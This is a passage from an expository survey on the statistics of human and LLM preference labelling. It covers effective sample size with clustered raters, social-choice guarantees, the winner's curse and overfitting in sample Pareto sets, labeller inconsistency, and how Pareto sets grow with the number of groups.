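The effective sample size can't exceed k/ρ, which is 400 here, however many labels each person gives. The pool has almost reached that ceiling, so another million labels from the same 40 people would add the equivalent of fewer than four independent labels. The planners of a German national health survey faced the same choice, because they selected places first and then residents within each place. They concluded in *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* that adding places was more efficient than examining more people in each.

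The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.2, but it is about students taught in groups, and the correlation between one person's labels could be quite different. With 40 labellers, the ceiling is 200 if ρ is 0.2 and 4,000 if ρ is 0.01.

The n in the bound on dissent is 40, the number of labellers, even though the effective sample size is 396. The effective sample size measures how precisely the labels estimate an average, such as how often labellers prefer one model's answers to another's. On any particular pair of answers, each labeller has one preference, and labelling 999 other pairs doesn't add people to the sample. n is also 40 if the question is which model each person prefers overall. A thousand labels from each person would measure those 40 preferences very well, but if all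 40 people preferred the same model, the upper bound on dissent would still be 7.2%.

Developers who use a language model as the labeller face an extreme version of this problem, because asking one model ten times does not replace asking ten people. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven openly available models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, with ten judgements of each answer. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, repeated judgements of the same answer had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A statistical method that assumed independence gave 95% intervals for how often the models accepted wrong answers. In all 42 settings, the interval missed the rate calculated from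 human labels.

### What changes when a study keeps track of raters

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much this matters for human ratings of AI. Datasets typically have three to five ratings per item and often don't identify the raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many ratings a developer needs to tell two models apart, but treated ratings of different items as coming from unrelated people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption.

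They used three datasets that identify the raters. In DICES-350, 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The Stanford toxicity dataset has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters, with the same raters working through each batch of 20 comments. D3code has 4,554 items that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. The simulation worked as follows:

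1. Draw items and raters at random from a dataset, allowing repeats, and treat their ratings as the human reference.
2. Draw raters again for the same items. Their ratings stand for the output of a model that imitates people perfectly.
3. Draw a third set in the same way and change 30% of the ratings at random. These stand for a worse model.
4. Measure how much closer the good model is to the reference than the worse one, and repeat the process 1,000 times.
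5. Check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce if the two models' ratings were mixed together.

Pandita and colleagues ran this in two versions. The first drew new raters for every item, which removes any link between one person's ratings. The second kept that link by using the same raters on all items (for DICES) or by keeping the toxicity batches together. For each version, they looked for the smallest total number of ratings that separated the models at the 5% level, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that total. They used D3code only in the first version.

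| Dataset and measure | Total ratings, link ignored | Total ratings, link kept | Raters per item, ignored → kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 → 100 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 | 1,000 | 9 → 20 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 | 2,500 | 1 → 1 |
| DICES, F1 score, with only 20% of ratings changed | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 → 100 |

Mean absolute error compares the full spread of ratings on each item, while accuracy and the F1 score compare only the most common rating. Keeping track of raters made the differences harder to detect in nearly every comparison, and often raised the best number of raters per item. The exception was accuracy on the toxicity data, where one rater per comment remained the best choice and the extra ratings went into more comments. But because the same raters handle a whole batch, covering more batches also requires more people.

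The individual numbers are rough because, above ten raters per item, the simulation tried only widely spaced values up to 100, so "40 → 100" shows a direction, not an exact requirement. The simulation also tested whether a developer can detect that one model is worse on average, which is easier than finding out whether anyone prefers it. Even so, the results are good evidence that analyses which ignore who gave each rating overstate what the ratings can show.

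### Qiu's representative social choice

The union bound requires counting comparisons, but a language model can produce a practically endless number of answers. Qiu's framework instead measures how flexible the set of candidates is.

In the simplest version, every issue has two possible outcomes, such as two answers to a prompt. A candidate is a set of choices, one for each issue. Some combinations of choices may be unavailable, because a language model may be unable to behave quite differently on similar prompts. The sample consists of person–issue pairs. For each pair, the developer draws an issue at random, with important issues more likely to be drawn, and records a random person's preference on it. A candidate's score is the share of pairs on which its choice matches the person's preference.

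Qiu measures flexibility with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard quantity in the theory of machine learning. It is the largest number of issues on which the candidates cover every possible combination of choices. Three yes-or-no issues have eight combinations, so a set of eight candidates can have a VC dimension of at most 3. If the dimension is V, Qiu shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's score in the sample is within ε of its score in the population, provided the number of pairs is at least

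(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

The constant c is unspecified, so the formula shows how the requirement grows but doesn't give a number of labellers. Halving the permitted error takes somewhat more than four times as many pairs, and doubling V takes somewhat more than twice as many. A more flexible set needs more data because it is more likely to include a candidate that fits the sample by luck. Once the bound holds, the candidate with the highest sample score has a true score at most 2ε below the best available, since the developer may have overestimated the winner by up to ε and underestimated the best candidate by up to ε.

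These scores are averages over people and issues. A candidate that matches 95% of preferences might go against everyone on 5% of issues, or against the same 5% of people on every issue. The theorem treats the two cases alike, although the second is much worse for that 5% of people.

### Pareto efficiency in Qiu's framework

Qiu adapts Pareto efficiency to samples with an axiom called probabilistic Pareto efficiency. Take two candidates, C and C′, that differ on a single issue, and suppose everyone in the population prefers C's choice on it. A rule for choosing candidates satisfies the axiom if the probability that it avoids C′ is at least 1 − e^(−α|S|), where |S| is the number of sampled pairs and α is a positive constant that depends on the two candidates. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign, without which the probability would be negative.)

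Picking the candidate with the highest sample score satisfies the axiom because C and C′ get the same score on every issue except the one on which they differ. If that issue comes up even once, the person asked must prefer C's choice and C scores higher, so C′ can win only if the issue never comes up. If it accounts for one draw in 1,000, the probability that 5,000 pairs all miss it is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%.

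The axiom therefore requires the rule to respect unanimity in the population. A developer with a unanimous pool has to reason from the sample to the population, and the axiom doesn't help with that. With enough data, the rule would very probably have rejected C′ in favour of C even if only 60% of users had preferred C's choice, so the rejection is no sign of unanimity. If 5,000 pairs are spread evenly over 1,000 issues, each issue has about five opinions. If all five agree, the upper bound on dissent is 45%, before any correction for looking at 1,000 issues.

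Larger samples don't remove every difficulty either. When issues have three or more outcomes and every combination of rankings is allowed, Qiu proves that no rule can satisfy probabilistic Pareto efficiency together with two other conditions. The first requires the rule's ranking of two outcomes to depend only on people's preferences between those two. The second requires the rule to settle on one order for any two outcomes as the sample grows, unless the population is evenly split between them. This is a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a central result of social choice theory.

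### Independent pairs and fixed pools

Qiu's theorem assumes that each pair involves a fresh draw from the population. In a pool of 40 people who each label 1,000 issues, the 40,000 pairs are not independent, so the developer can't use 40,000 as the sample size. As a rough guide, the permitted error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent pairs. Using the effective sample size of 396 instead of 40,000 would make the permitted error about ten times larger.

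Drawing a new person for every label, however, hides which preferences are held by the same person. Halpern and colleagues note that with one comparison per person, a population in which everyone is indifferent can look the same as one divided evenly between two strong and opposite views. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) studied how many comparisons per person are enough to avoid this confusion. In their model, a person's benefit from an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, with weights that vary from person to person. The researchers can choose comparisons that vary the features in any combination.

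One comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average benefit, but not to learn how unequally people benefit. Suppose one population is split evenly between people who want formal answers and people who want informal ones, and another is split evenly between people who want long answers and people who want short ones. If both splits are perfectly symmetrical, every comparison comes out 50–50 in both populations. Two comparisons per person distinguish the populations, because a person's first choice then helps to predict the second. Ge and colleagues proved that two are enough to recover the distribution of preferences, given enough people. If their assumptions hold, a developer who can afford 40,000 labels could ask 20,000 people two questions each and learn how common dissenting preferences are and which of them tend to occur in the same person.

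## How a Pareto set chosen from sampled scores overfits

A developer who computes a Pareto set usually chooses a candidate from it, and also treats the scores that put the candidate in the set as evidence of how good it is. This evidence is biased because candidates whose scores are too high by chance are more likely to get in. Overfitting means choosing a candidate for features of the sample that do not hold in the population, and it can happen even when the developer draws labellers at random and all of them answer honestly.

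### The winner's curse

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, and exactly half the members of some group approve of each one. For each candidate, the developer asks 20 randomly chosen members of the group whether they approve. A typical candidate gets about 10 approvals, but the highest-scoring one gets 15.5 on average, or about 77%. If 20 new members judged that candidate, its expected approval would be 50%. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

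Real candidates differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the best-looking candidate's score overstates its true value. Leaving out errors that all candidates share, it is

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of the variation in those scores that reflects real differences, and κ is the number of standard deviations by which the best candidate is expected to exceed the average, about 2.5 for 100 candidates. In the example, h² is 0 and σ is about 11 percentage points, so the formula gives 28 points, close to the exact figure of 27. If real differences accounted for half the variation, σ would be about 16 points and the overstatement about 20. The winner's measured approval would be roughly 90%, but its true approval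 would be about 70%. That is still well above the average of 50%, so the selection would have been worthwhile, but half of the apparent gain would be luck.

The bias can be worse when a developer keeps an update only if it seems to help. An update that actually lowers approval by 5 points, measured with a standard error of 5 points, will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain averages 2.6 points, which is 7.6 points above the true change.

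A search over several groups repeats the problem in each group. Suppose the developer also asks 20 people from a second group about each of the 100 candidates, and half of that whole group approves of each one too. The winner in group 1 will have about 77% approval in the group 1 sample and about 50% in the group 2 sample, while a different candidate will probably have the reverse. Both will normally be in the sample Pareto set. There is no real trade-off, because every candidate serves both groups equally well, but the developer would see one and might spend a lot of effort deciding which group to favour.

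A search can overstate a candidate's score and still choose well. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined 12 runs of an automated search for prompts that help a model detect toxic text in several languages. The search scored each prompt by its accuracy on the group where it did worst. The paper compared the prompt the search picked in each run with the best prompt from that run. To avoid exaggerating the best prompt's lead, the analysis chose that prompt on half of the test data and measured its lead on the other half. The average lead was −0.001, and the data ruled out a lead above 0.011. The search had lost almost nothing because the prompts in each run were practically equivalent. This result comes from one benchmark and one model, but it shows why a gap between the best and second-best candidates in a sample may matter very little.

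### One panel for all candidates, or one panel each

The overstatement also depends on whether the same people judge every candidate. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) proves a worst-case limit of c√V on the overstatement for M candidates with unbiased scores whose variances sum to V. Here c is √((M − 1)/(2M)) if the errors are independent, and (M − 1)/M if no two candidates' errors are negatively correlated. These limits are too loose to be useful when there are many candidates. With the 100 candidates above, the limit for independent errors is 79 points, nearly three times the actual overstatement.

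In their simulations, they compared eight versions of the same language model, using 64 test questions in total. When each version had its own eight questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the winner's reported accuracy exceeded the best version's true accuracy by 18.9 percentage points on average. When all eight versions answered the same 64 questions, the excess was only 3.1 points. Across all the tests and question totals they tried, sharing the questions typically cut the excess to about a fifth. The excess shrinks partly because each version answers more questions, and partly because a hard question lowers every version's score at once and so has less effect on which one wins.

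The questions here correspond to labellers. By analogy, having 64 people judge all eight candidates is better than dividing them into eight panels of eight, although it takes eight times as many judgements. The same simulations also confirm that the winner's score is affected more than the choice of winner. Even when the versions were tested on separate questions, the winning version was on average only 2.5 points less accurate than the best one.

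### Good candidates have near-equivalents in the sample Pareto set

Luck affects the whole Pareto set as well as its extremes. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (Súkeník and Lampert, 2022) gave the first theoretical analysis of how a Pareto set computed from a sample relates to the true one. Its objectives are losses, so lower is better. A developer comparing groups could define a candidate's loss in a group as the percentage of that group who are dissatisfied with the candidate.

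They assume that, with high probability, a candidate's measured loss is within some margin C of its true loss, for every candidate and every group at once. Suppose C is 3 percentage points. Then every truly efficient candidate has a counterpart in the sample Pareto set that is at most 6 points worse for any group:

1. Let x be a truly efficient candidate. If x is in the sample Pareto set, it is its own counterpart.
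2. Otherwise, some member y of the sample Pareto set dominates x in the sample. In every group, y's measured dissatisfaction is no higher than x's.
3. The true figure for y is at most 3 points above its measured figure, and the measured figure for x is at most 3 points above its true one. So y is truly at most 6 points worse than x in any group.

A developer who keeps the whole sample Pareto set therefore loses little of value. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which three labellers eliminated the favourite of 997 other people, because those three were not a random sample of the 997 and so no small margin C applied.

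### Bad candidates can be in it too

The converse is false, because a member of the sample Pareto set can be far worse than a truly efficient candidate. The figures below are the percentages of each group that are dissatisfied.

| | Group 1, true | Group 1, measured | Group 2, true | Group 2, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate X | 10 | 10 | 30 | 31 |
| Candidate Y | 40 | 40 | 31 | 30 |

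X truly dominates Y, but the sample scores for group 2 are off by one point for each candidate, which is enough to make Y look slightly better there. Y is then in the sample Pareto set, although choosing it over X would leave another 30% of group 1 dissatisfied and benefit nobody. In general, Súkeník and Lampert guarantee only that a candidate in the sample Pareto set is at most 2C worse than any given rival for at least one group, and Y meets that standard because of group 2.

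They recover the full converse under a condition they call ray completeness, which requires that, for any positive ratios between the groups' losses, some truly efficient candidate has losses in exactly those ratios. Y's true losses are in the ratio 40 to 31. The table has no efficient candidate with that ratio, but under ray completeness there would be one, Z. Y could not be much worse than Z for both groups, because Z would then have dominated it in the sample. Y also could not be much worse for one group while being better for the other, because its losses are in the same ratio as Z's. Y would therefore be nearly as good as Z for both groups.

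The condition is very demanding, because "any positive ratios" includes 1 to 1,000. At that ratio, if 5% of group 1 dislike every answer the model could give, dissatisfaction in group 2 would have to be 5,000%. Súkeník and Lampert do not expect ray completeness to hold in most real situations.

### A counterexample with coin flips

Súkeník and Lampert show that the converse needs an extra condition by constructing a case in which a Pareto set fills up with useless candidates. Their case uses classifiers that assign one of two labels to each point on a line, with a limit on how many times the label can change. A similar example with people is easier to picture. Suppose a system uses age to decide whether each user gets long or short answers. The developer wants to switch between long and short at as few ages as possible, and to give as few people as possible the type they do not want. Suppose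 also that each person's preference is a coin flip, unrelated to age.

Every rule will then disappoint half of all users. The only truly efficient rules are giving everyone long answers and giving everyone short answers, because they have the same error as the other rules but involve no changes.

Now take ten labellers who, from youngest to oldest, want long, long, short, long, short, short, short, long, long and short answers. The best rules for these ten people are:

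| Changes between long and short | Labellers given the wrong type | In the sample Pareto set? | Users given the wrong type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 10 | Yes | 50% |
| 1 | 3 of 10 | Yes | 50% |
| 2 | 2 of 10 | Yes | 50% |
| 3 | 1 of 10 | Yes | 50% |
| 4 | 1 of 10 | No: 3 changes do as well | 50% |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | Yes | 50% |

The rule with five changes satisfies every labeller but is no better for users than the simplest rule. A developer reading the table would see a smooth trade-off between simplicity and satisfaction that does not exist.

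A larger pool does not remove the problem. With 10,000 labellers, one more change would typically reduce the measured error by less than a percentage point, but there would nearly always be some reduction, and any reduction, however small, is enough for dominance. The problem also remains when the developer knows one objective exactly, such as the number of changes here, because noise in the other objective is enough to cause it.

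### Why a fixed overall score is safer

Súkeník and Lampert also studied combining the objectives into one score. In the example of X and Y, a developer who minimises the average of the two groups' dissatisfaction picks X, because its measured average is 20.5% and Y's is 35%. The one-point error in group 2 doesn't change the choice, because Y's large disadvantage in group 1 outweighs its small apparent advantage in group 2.

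If every group's figure is accurate to within 3 points, so is the average. The chosen candidate's true average is then at most 6 points (twice that margin) worse than that of the best available candidate, as in Qiu's framework. Súkeník and Lampert prove similar guarantees for a broad class of overall scores, including the dissatisfaction of the worst-off group. These hold for all weightings at once, so a developer can try as many as they like without weakening the guarantees.

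But the guarantee covers only the overall score. If the developer puts 99% of the weight on group 2, Y wins in the sample by 30.1 to 30.8. Its true score is only 1.3 points worse than X's, so the guarantee holds even though group 1 is 30 points worse off. The developer also has to choose the weights, which the Pareto standard doesn't require.

Wegel, So and colleagues (2025), in *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*, asked how many labels a developer needs to learn such trade-offs when unlabelled data are plentiful. For a language model, unlabelled data could be unrated prompts from each group. A model that balances several groups may need to be more complex than a model for any one group, and so require more labels.

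Whether this extra complexity requires more labels depends on how the training method scores errors. If it counts each prediction as right or wrong, the number of labels must grow at least in proportion to Kd/ε², where K is the number of groups, d is the VC dimension of the more complex set of models and ε is the permitted error. This holds even if the developer already knows the best prediction for every group and has unlimited prompts, because a good compromise also depends on the size of each group's majority. The developer may know that most of group 1 prefers A and most of group 2 prefers B without knowing whether those majorities are 51% or 99%.

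The result is better for squared error and for cross-entropy, which Bradley–Terry fitting uses. With these losses, the best prediction is the share of people who prefer A, which contains the missing information. Wegel and colleagues train a separate model for each group on the labelled data, use those models to label the unrated prompts, and fit the compromise to those labels. The number of human labels needed then depends only on how complex the groups' own models are.

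That could save a developer a lot of money, but it does not make the converse hold, because the guarantees are again for overall scores. The extra labels also come from models of the people already in the pool, so they add no information about anyone else. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) gives a finite-sample guarantee for a Pareto front learned from an expert's comparisons, but the guarantee requires comparisons that vary the options' features in every direction and sometimes pair options with identical features. Ordinary preference datasets are not designed to do this.

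### What happened to Pareto sets on new data

In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) appear to have been the first to propose a way to measure this kind of overfitting. They used the German credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants, 30% of them in the class that a model has to detect. The two objectives were precision, the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that the model detects. In each trial, they trained a model with randomly chosen settings on 60% of the data. They chose the Pareto set using the models' scores on another 20%, the validation data, and then used the last 20%, the test data, to measure how those models did on new cases.

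They scored each set of models by its hypervolume, where larger is better. With two objectives, this is the area of the region above a fixed reference point containing every point that at least one model in the set matches or beats on both objectives. Suppose one model has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4, another has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.7, and the reference point is zero on both. The models cover rectangles with areas of 0.32 and 0.35, which overlap by 0.20, so the hypervolume is 0.47.

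Some models chosen for being efficient on the validation data dominate other chosen models on the test data. Feurer and colleagues therefore report two test values, one for an optimistic front and one for a pessimistic front. The optimistic front contains the chosen models that no other chosen model dominates on the test data, as if users always avoided the dominated ones. The pessimistic front contains the chosen models that dominate none of the others on the test data, as if users were always unlucky. A large gap between the two values means that the validation data were a poor guide to performance on the test data.

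| Model | Trials | Validation hypervolume | Pessimistic test value | Optimistic test value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 50 | 0.5660 | 0.5651 | 0.5833 |
| Random forest | 100 | 0.6357 | 0.5972 | 0.6128 |
| Random forest | 200 | 0.6426 | 0.6060 | 0.6272 |
| Random forest | 500 | 0.6563 | 0.5721 | 0.6382 |
| Linear model | 50 | 0.5804 | 0.5970 | 0.5989 |
| Linear model | 100 | 0.5943 | 0.5628 | 0.5798 |
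| Linear model | 200 | 0.6330 | 0.5860 | 0.5994 |
| Linear model | 500 | 0.6340 | 0.5641 | 0.5918 |

For random forests, going from 200 to 500 trials raised the validation hypervolume from 0.6426 to 0.6563. The pessimistic test value fell from 0.6060 to 0.5721, while the optimistic one rose. So the longer search found some better models, but it also added models to the set that did much worse on new data, and users could not use the validation scores to tell which were which. For the linear model, both test values fell.

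These tests used precision and recall, which measure two aspects of the same predictions, whereas a developer comparing groups of labellers has scores from different people. Feurer and colleagues also used a single random split of a small dataset, which they chose because small datasets give variable results. Their experiment shows that a longer search can make a Pareto set worse on new data, but not how often this happens, either in general or with chatbot ratings.

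### Correcting the scores during the search

If overestimation follows a pattern, a developer can try to predict and subtract it. Cattelani and Fortino (2023), in *Dual-stage optimizer for systematic overestimation adjustment applied to multi-objective genetic algorithms*, did this in medical research. They were looking for small sets of genes whose activity predicts a patient's cancer subtype or survival, so their objectives were accurate prediction and few genes. Their method has three steps:

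1. Run the search several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time. For every solution found, record how much better it looked during the search than on the patients left out.
2. Train a model to predict this overestimation from the solution's original score, the variability of that score and the number of genes.
3. Run the search again on all the data, subtracting the predicted overestimation from each score before comparing solutions.

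The third step is new, since earlier corrections adjusted the winner's score only after the choice. Cattelani and Fortino tested five kinds of prediction model in eight setups with kidney and breast cancer data. In some setups they tested the solutions on a separate group of Swedish patients, the closest parallel to going from labellers to users. Models based on decision trees made the expected scores most accurate but did not significantly improve the gene sets. Two other models produced better gene sets than an uncorrected search, each in seven of the eight setups.

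One of those two successes is puzzling because the model involved subtracts the same typical overestimation from every solution, which cannot change which solutions dominate which. The improvement must have come from chance or from some other way the search or the performance measure uses the scores, so the size of the benefit should be treated with caution.

These tests did not use labellers either. A developer could build a similar correction from labeller data, since each candidate has a score and a measure of how much that score varies. However, the correction would be fitted to held-out labellers from the same pool, so it could reduce errors due to chance but could not account for kinds of people the pool never included.

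### Held-out data and fitted models

The simpler remedy is to choose a candidate using one set of labellers and test it with others, known as held-out labellers. If the developer then uses the test results to choose again, the held-out labellers become part of the pool, and the developer needs new ones for the next test.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a version of this for prompts that developers tune on benchmark questions. They freeze a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly split a fresh set of questions in two. In each split, they use one part to set each prompt's weight and the other to measure how well the weighted shortlist does. Averaging over many splits makes the result less dependent on any one split. The result describes the whole procedure of choosing from the shortlist, and its uncertainty estimate accounts for that choice.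 In tests with eleven open models, the method sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

However, held-out data can fail as a safeguard if they are used only to fit the model that does the evaluation. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines research that fits a model to past data, uses it to choose better decisions, and then uses a model to predict the improvement. It identifies 55 such papers in *Management Science*, 53 of which relied on these predictions for their claimed improvements. It also proves that training the evaluating model on separate data is not enough if the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true relationship.

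Their example also works with answer length. Suppose approval rises in a straight line from zero for an empty answer to 80% at 95% of the maximum length, then drops steeply to zero at the maximum, perhaps because such answers break off mid-sentence. A developer collects ratings of answers of every length and fits a straight line through zero. The line fits reasonably well, with a typical error of about 10 points, but it predicts that approval will be highest at the maximum length, at 78%. The developer therefore chooses the maximum length, where actual approval is zero. Refitting the line to ratings from new labellers would give the same 78%, because the error comes from using a straight line and not from the people in the sample.

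Models that can represent the truth may fail too, because methods for fitting them usually pull uncertain estimates towards zero. Bastani and colleagues tested this on the assignment of refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. In their simulated data, no assignment could improve the overall employment rate, yet standard methods predicted gains of around 60%, similar to the 22–75% in published studies of real refugees. The simulation shows that the method could have produced the published gains even if no improvement was possible, but it does not show that those gains are false.

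A reward model is a fitted model of this kind. If a developer tunes a language model with one reward model and evaluates it with another, trained on data from held-out labellers, both may give the same unusual answers scores that are too high. Showing the tuned model's answers to held-out people is a safer test. Bastani and colleagues note that the problem does not arise when the list of options is fixed, the same option applies to everyone, and the evaluation is a plain average of observed outcomes. Comparing five finished models on new, randomly chosen labellers meets these conditions.

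### Labels that labellers would not repeat

Even direct ratings are of limited use if people would rate differently tomorrow. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels do not record a settled preference. They cite decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

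They tested this on two datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers out of 100. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items where the same person rated both, 136 pairs (20%) had ratings at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A robustness check in the appendix, on a much larger set of pairs, gives a rate of 55%, so the true frequency is unclear.

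The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), contains ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts that they judged to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for one pair and 24% for a pair about a nuclear reactor. The average ratings for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so some labellers may have seen a real difference that the researchers did not.

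The paper reports in its abstract and main text that removing the more inconsistent labellers reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. For an analysis in the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five labellers per prompt and took the majority view. Compared with draws from the whole pool, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of labellers, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The appendix does not give the total number of prompts or explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Since keeping only the less consistent half also changed verdicts, some of the changes may come from using half the pool.

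The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares the variation in a person's ratings across different prompts on the same theme with the variation across random prompts. Someone who rates a mild story about cruelty to animals at 20 and a graphic one at 90 would count as inconsistent, even though those ratings are reasonable. The labellers who counted as more consistent also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the others therefore makes the pool stricter, but the analysis doesn't show that the stricter ratings are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

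There is also evidence that much of the disagreement is real. *PluriHarms* found that methods adapted to individual labellers predicted their ratings significantly better than consensus-based methods, which would be impossible if people's differences were only noise. Its labellers were all in the United States and rated prompts in English, so these findings may not extend to other users.

Unstable labels add noise to every objective, which can enlarge the Pareto set and put the wrong candidates in it. They also make held-out labellers a weaker check. Testing on new people will reveal a candidate chosen by luck, but if a question's wording pushes most people towards the same answer, it will push held-out labellers who see the same wording that way too. Their agreement would show that the result is repeatable, but not that anyone cares about it.

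Developers can check for instability cheaply by asking labellers some questions twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers cannot avoid the check by screening labellers in advance. Repetition does not detect consistent misunderstandings, such as when a labeller always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" but the developer meant "comforting".

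## How the Pareto set grows with the number of groups

Like noise, a large number of groups can fill a Pareto set with candidates that are no better than the rest, even when every score is exact. A candidate drops out of the set only if some rival is at least as good for every group, so each added group gives the candidate another chance to stay in. Developers have a good reason to use many groups, because the average of a large group can hide the people who lose. But as they add groups, the Pareto set soon excludes almost no candidates.

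### If groups' preferences were unrelated

The simplest model assumes that each group ranks the candidates in a random order, without ties and independently of the other groups. *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games* (1981) used this model for players bargaining over a fixed list of outcomes. Each group prefers candidate A to candidate B with probability 1/2, so A dominates B across d groups with probability 2^(−d), which is 1 in 1,024 for ten groups.

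Let M(n, d) be the expected number of efficient candidates out of n when there are d groups. With one group, only its favourite is efficient, so M(n, 1) = 1. For more groups, the number can be built up one group at a time:

1. List the candidates in the order that the last group ranks them, best first.
2. The candidate in position u can be dominated only by the u − 1 candidates above it, because the last group prefers it to all the others.
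3. It is therefore efficient exactly when it is efficient among the top u candidates for the remaining d − 1 groups.
4. Those groups' rankings are unrelated to the order of the list, so each of the top u candidates has the same chance of being efficient for them, which is M(u, d − 1)/u.
5. Adding up these chances for every position gives

M(n, d) = M(1, d − 1)/1 + M(2, d − 1)/2 + … + M(n, d − 1)/n.

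Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, give an equivalent formula for the chance that a particular candidate is efficient. For two groups and 100 candidates, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Groups | Chance that A dominates B | Expected number efficient, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 5.2 |
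| 3 | 12.5% | 14.3 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 27.9 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 43.9 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 72.5 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 93.8 |
| 13 | 0.01% | 99.0 |

Testing more candidates helps a little, because each one has more rivals that might dominate it. With five groups, increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000 reduces the efficient share from 44% to about 16%, but it leaves the developer with about 157 efficient candidates to choose from instead of 44.

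The Pareto set grows more slowly when ratings are coarse. Suppose each group only approves or disapproves of each candidate, with equal probability. With five groups, about 3 candidates in 100 will have every group's approval, and each of these dominates every candidate that doesn't. A formula from Jacobovic and Zuk gives an expected Pareto set of about 4 candidates out of 100 for five groups, 16 for ten and 82 for twenty. The drawback is that yes-or-no ratings don't record any difference between two candidates that a group approves of.

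Groups usually agree to some extent, so real Pareto sets are smaller than predicted by the model, which assumes unrelated objectives. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) calculates Pareto sets from people's votes between language models on Arena and two related platforms. Its objectives are kinds of task, such as coding and mathematics, and a language model that is good at one tends to be good at others. Across five kinds of task, 3 of 35 language models were efficient, compared with a prediction of about 22. Across eight categories of image question, 3 of 12 were efficient, compared with a prediction of about 12. The prediction was closest for nine kinds of web search, where 5 of 8 were efficient, compared with a prediction of 8. These results show that assuming unrelated objectives can lead to very inaccurate predictions for tasks, but they don't measure how far groups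 of people agree.

### The point at which nothing is dominated

A rough bound shows why the set fills up so quickly. Among 100 candidates there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs of a candidate and a rival that might dominate it. With ten groups, the rival in each pair has a 1 in 1,024 chance of dominating, so the expected number of cases of dominance is 9.7. Each dominated candidate accounts for at least one case, so at least 90 candidates are expected to be efficient, in line with the 93.8 in the table.

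Each new group halves the expected number of cases. It reaches about one when 2^d equals n², which means

d = 2 log₂ n.

For 100 candidates, that is about 13 groups. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, proved that this is a sharp threshold when the number of candidates is large. If the number of groups stays well below it, the number of dominated candidates grows without limit as candidates are added. If it stays well above, the chance that any candidate is dominated goes to zero. Close to the threshold, the number of dominated candidates follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events, with mean 2^(−c), where c is the number of groups minus the threshold. With 100 candidates and 13 groups, c is about −0.3, so the mean is 1.2 and there is roughly a 30% chance that no candidate is dominated. The exact mean is 1.0, so the theorem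 gives a good approximation even for 100 candidates.

Ilienko and Jin also found that, near the threshold, almost every dominated candidate is dominated by only one rival. Such a candidate would have been efficient if the developer had not trained that rival.

Jacobovic and Zuk had earlier found a lower threshold at the natural logarithm of n, which is 4.6 for 100 candidates. Around this threshold, a particular candidate goes from probably dominated to probably efficient. The two results are compatible because even when each candidate has a 94% chance of being efficient, about six in 100 will still be dominated.

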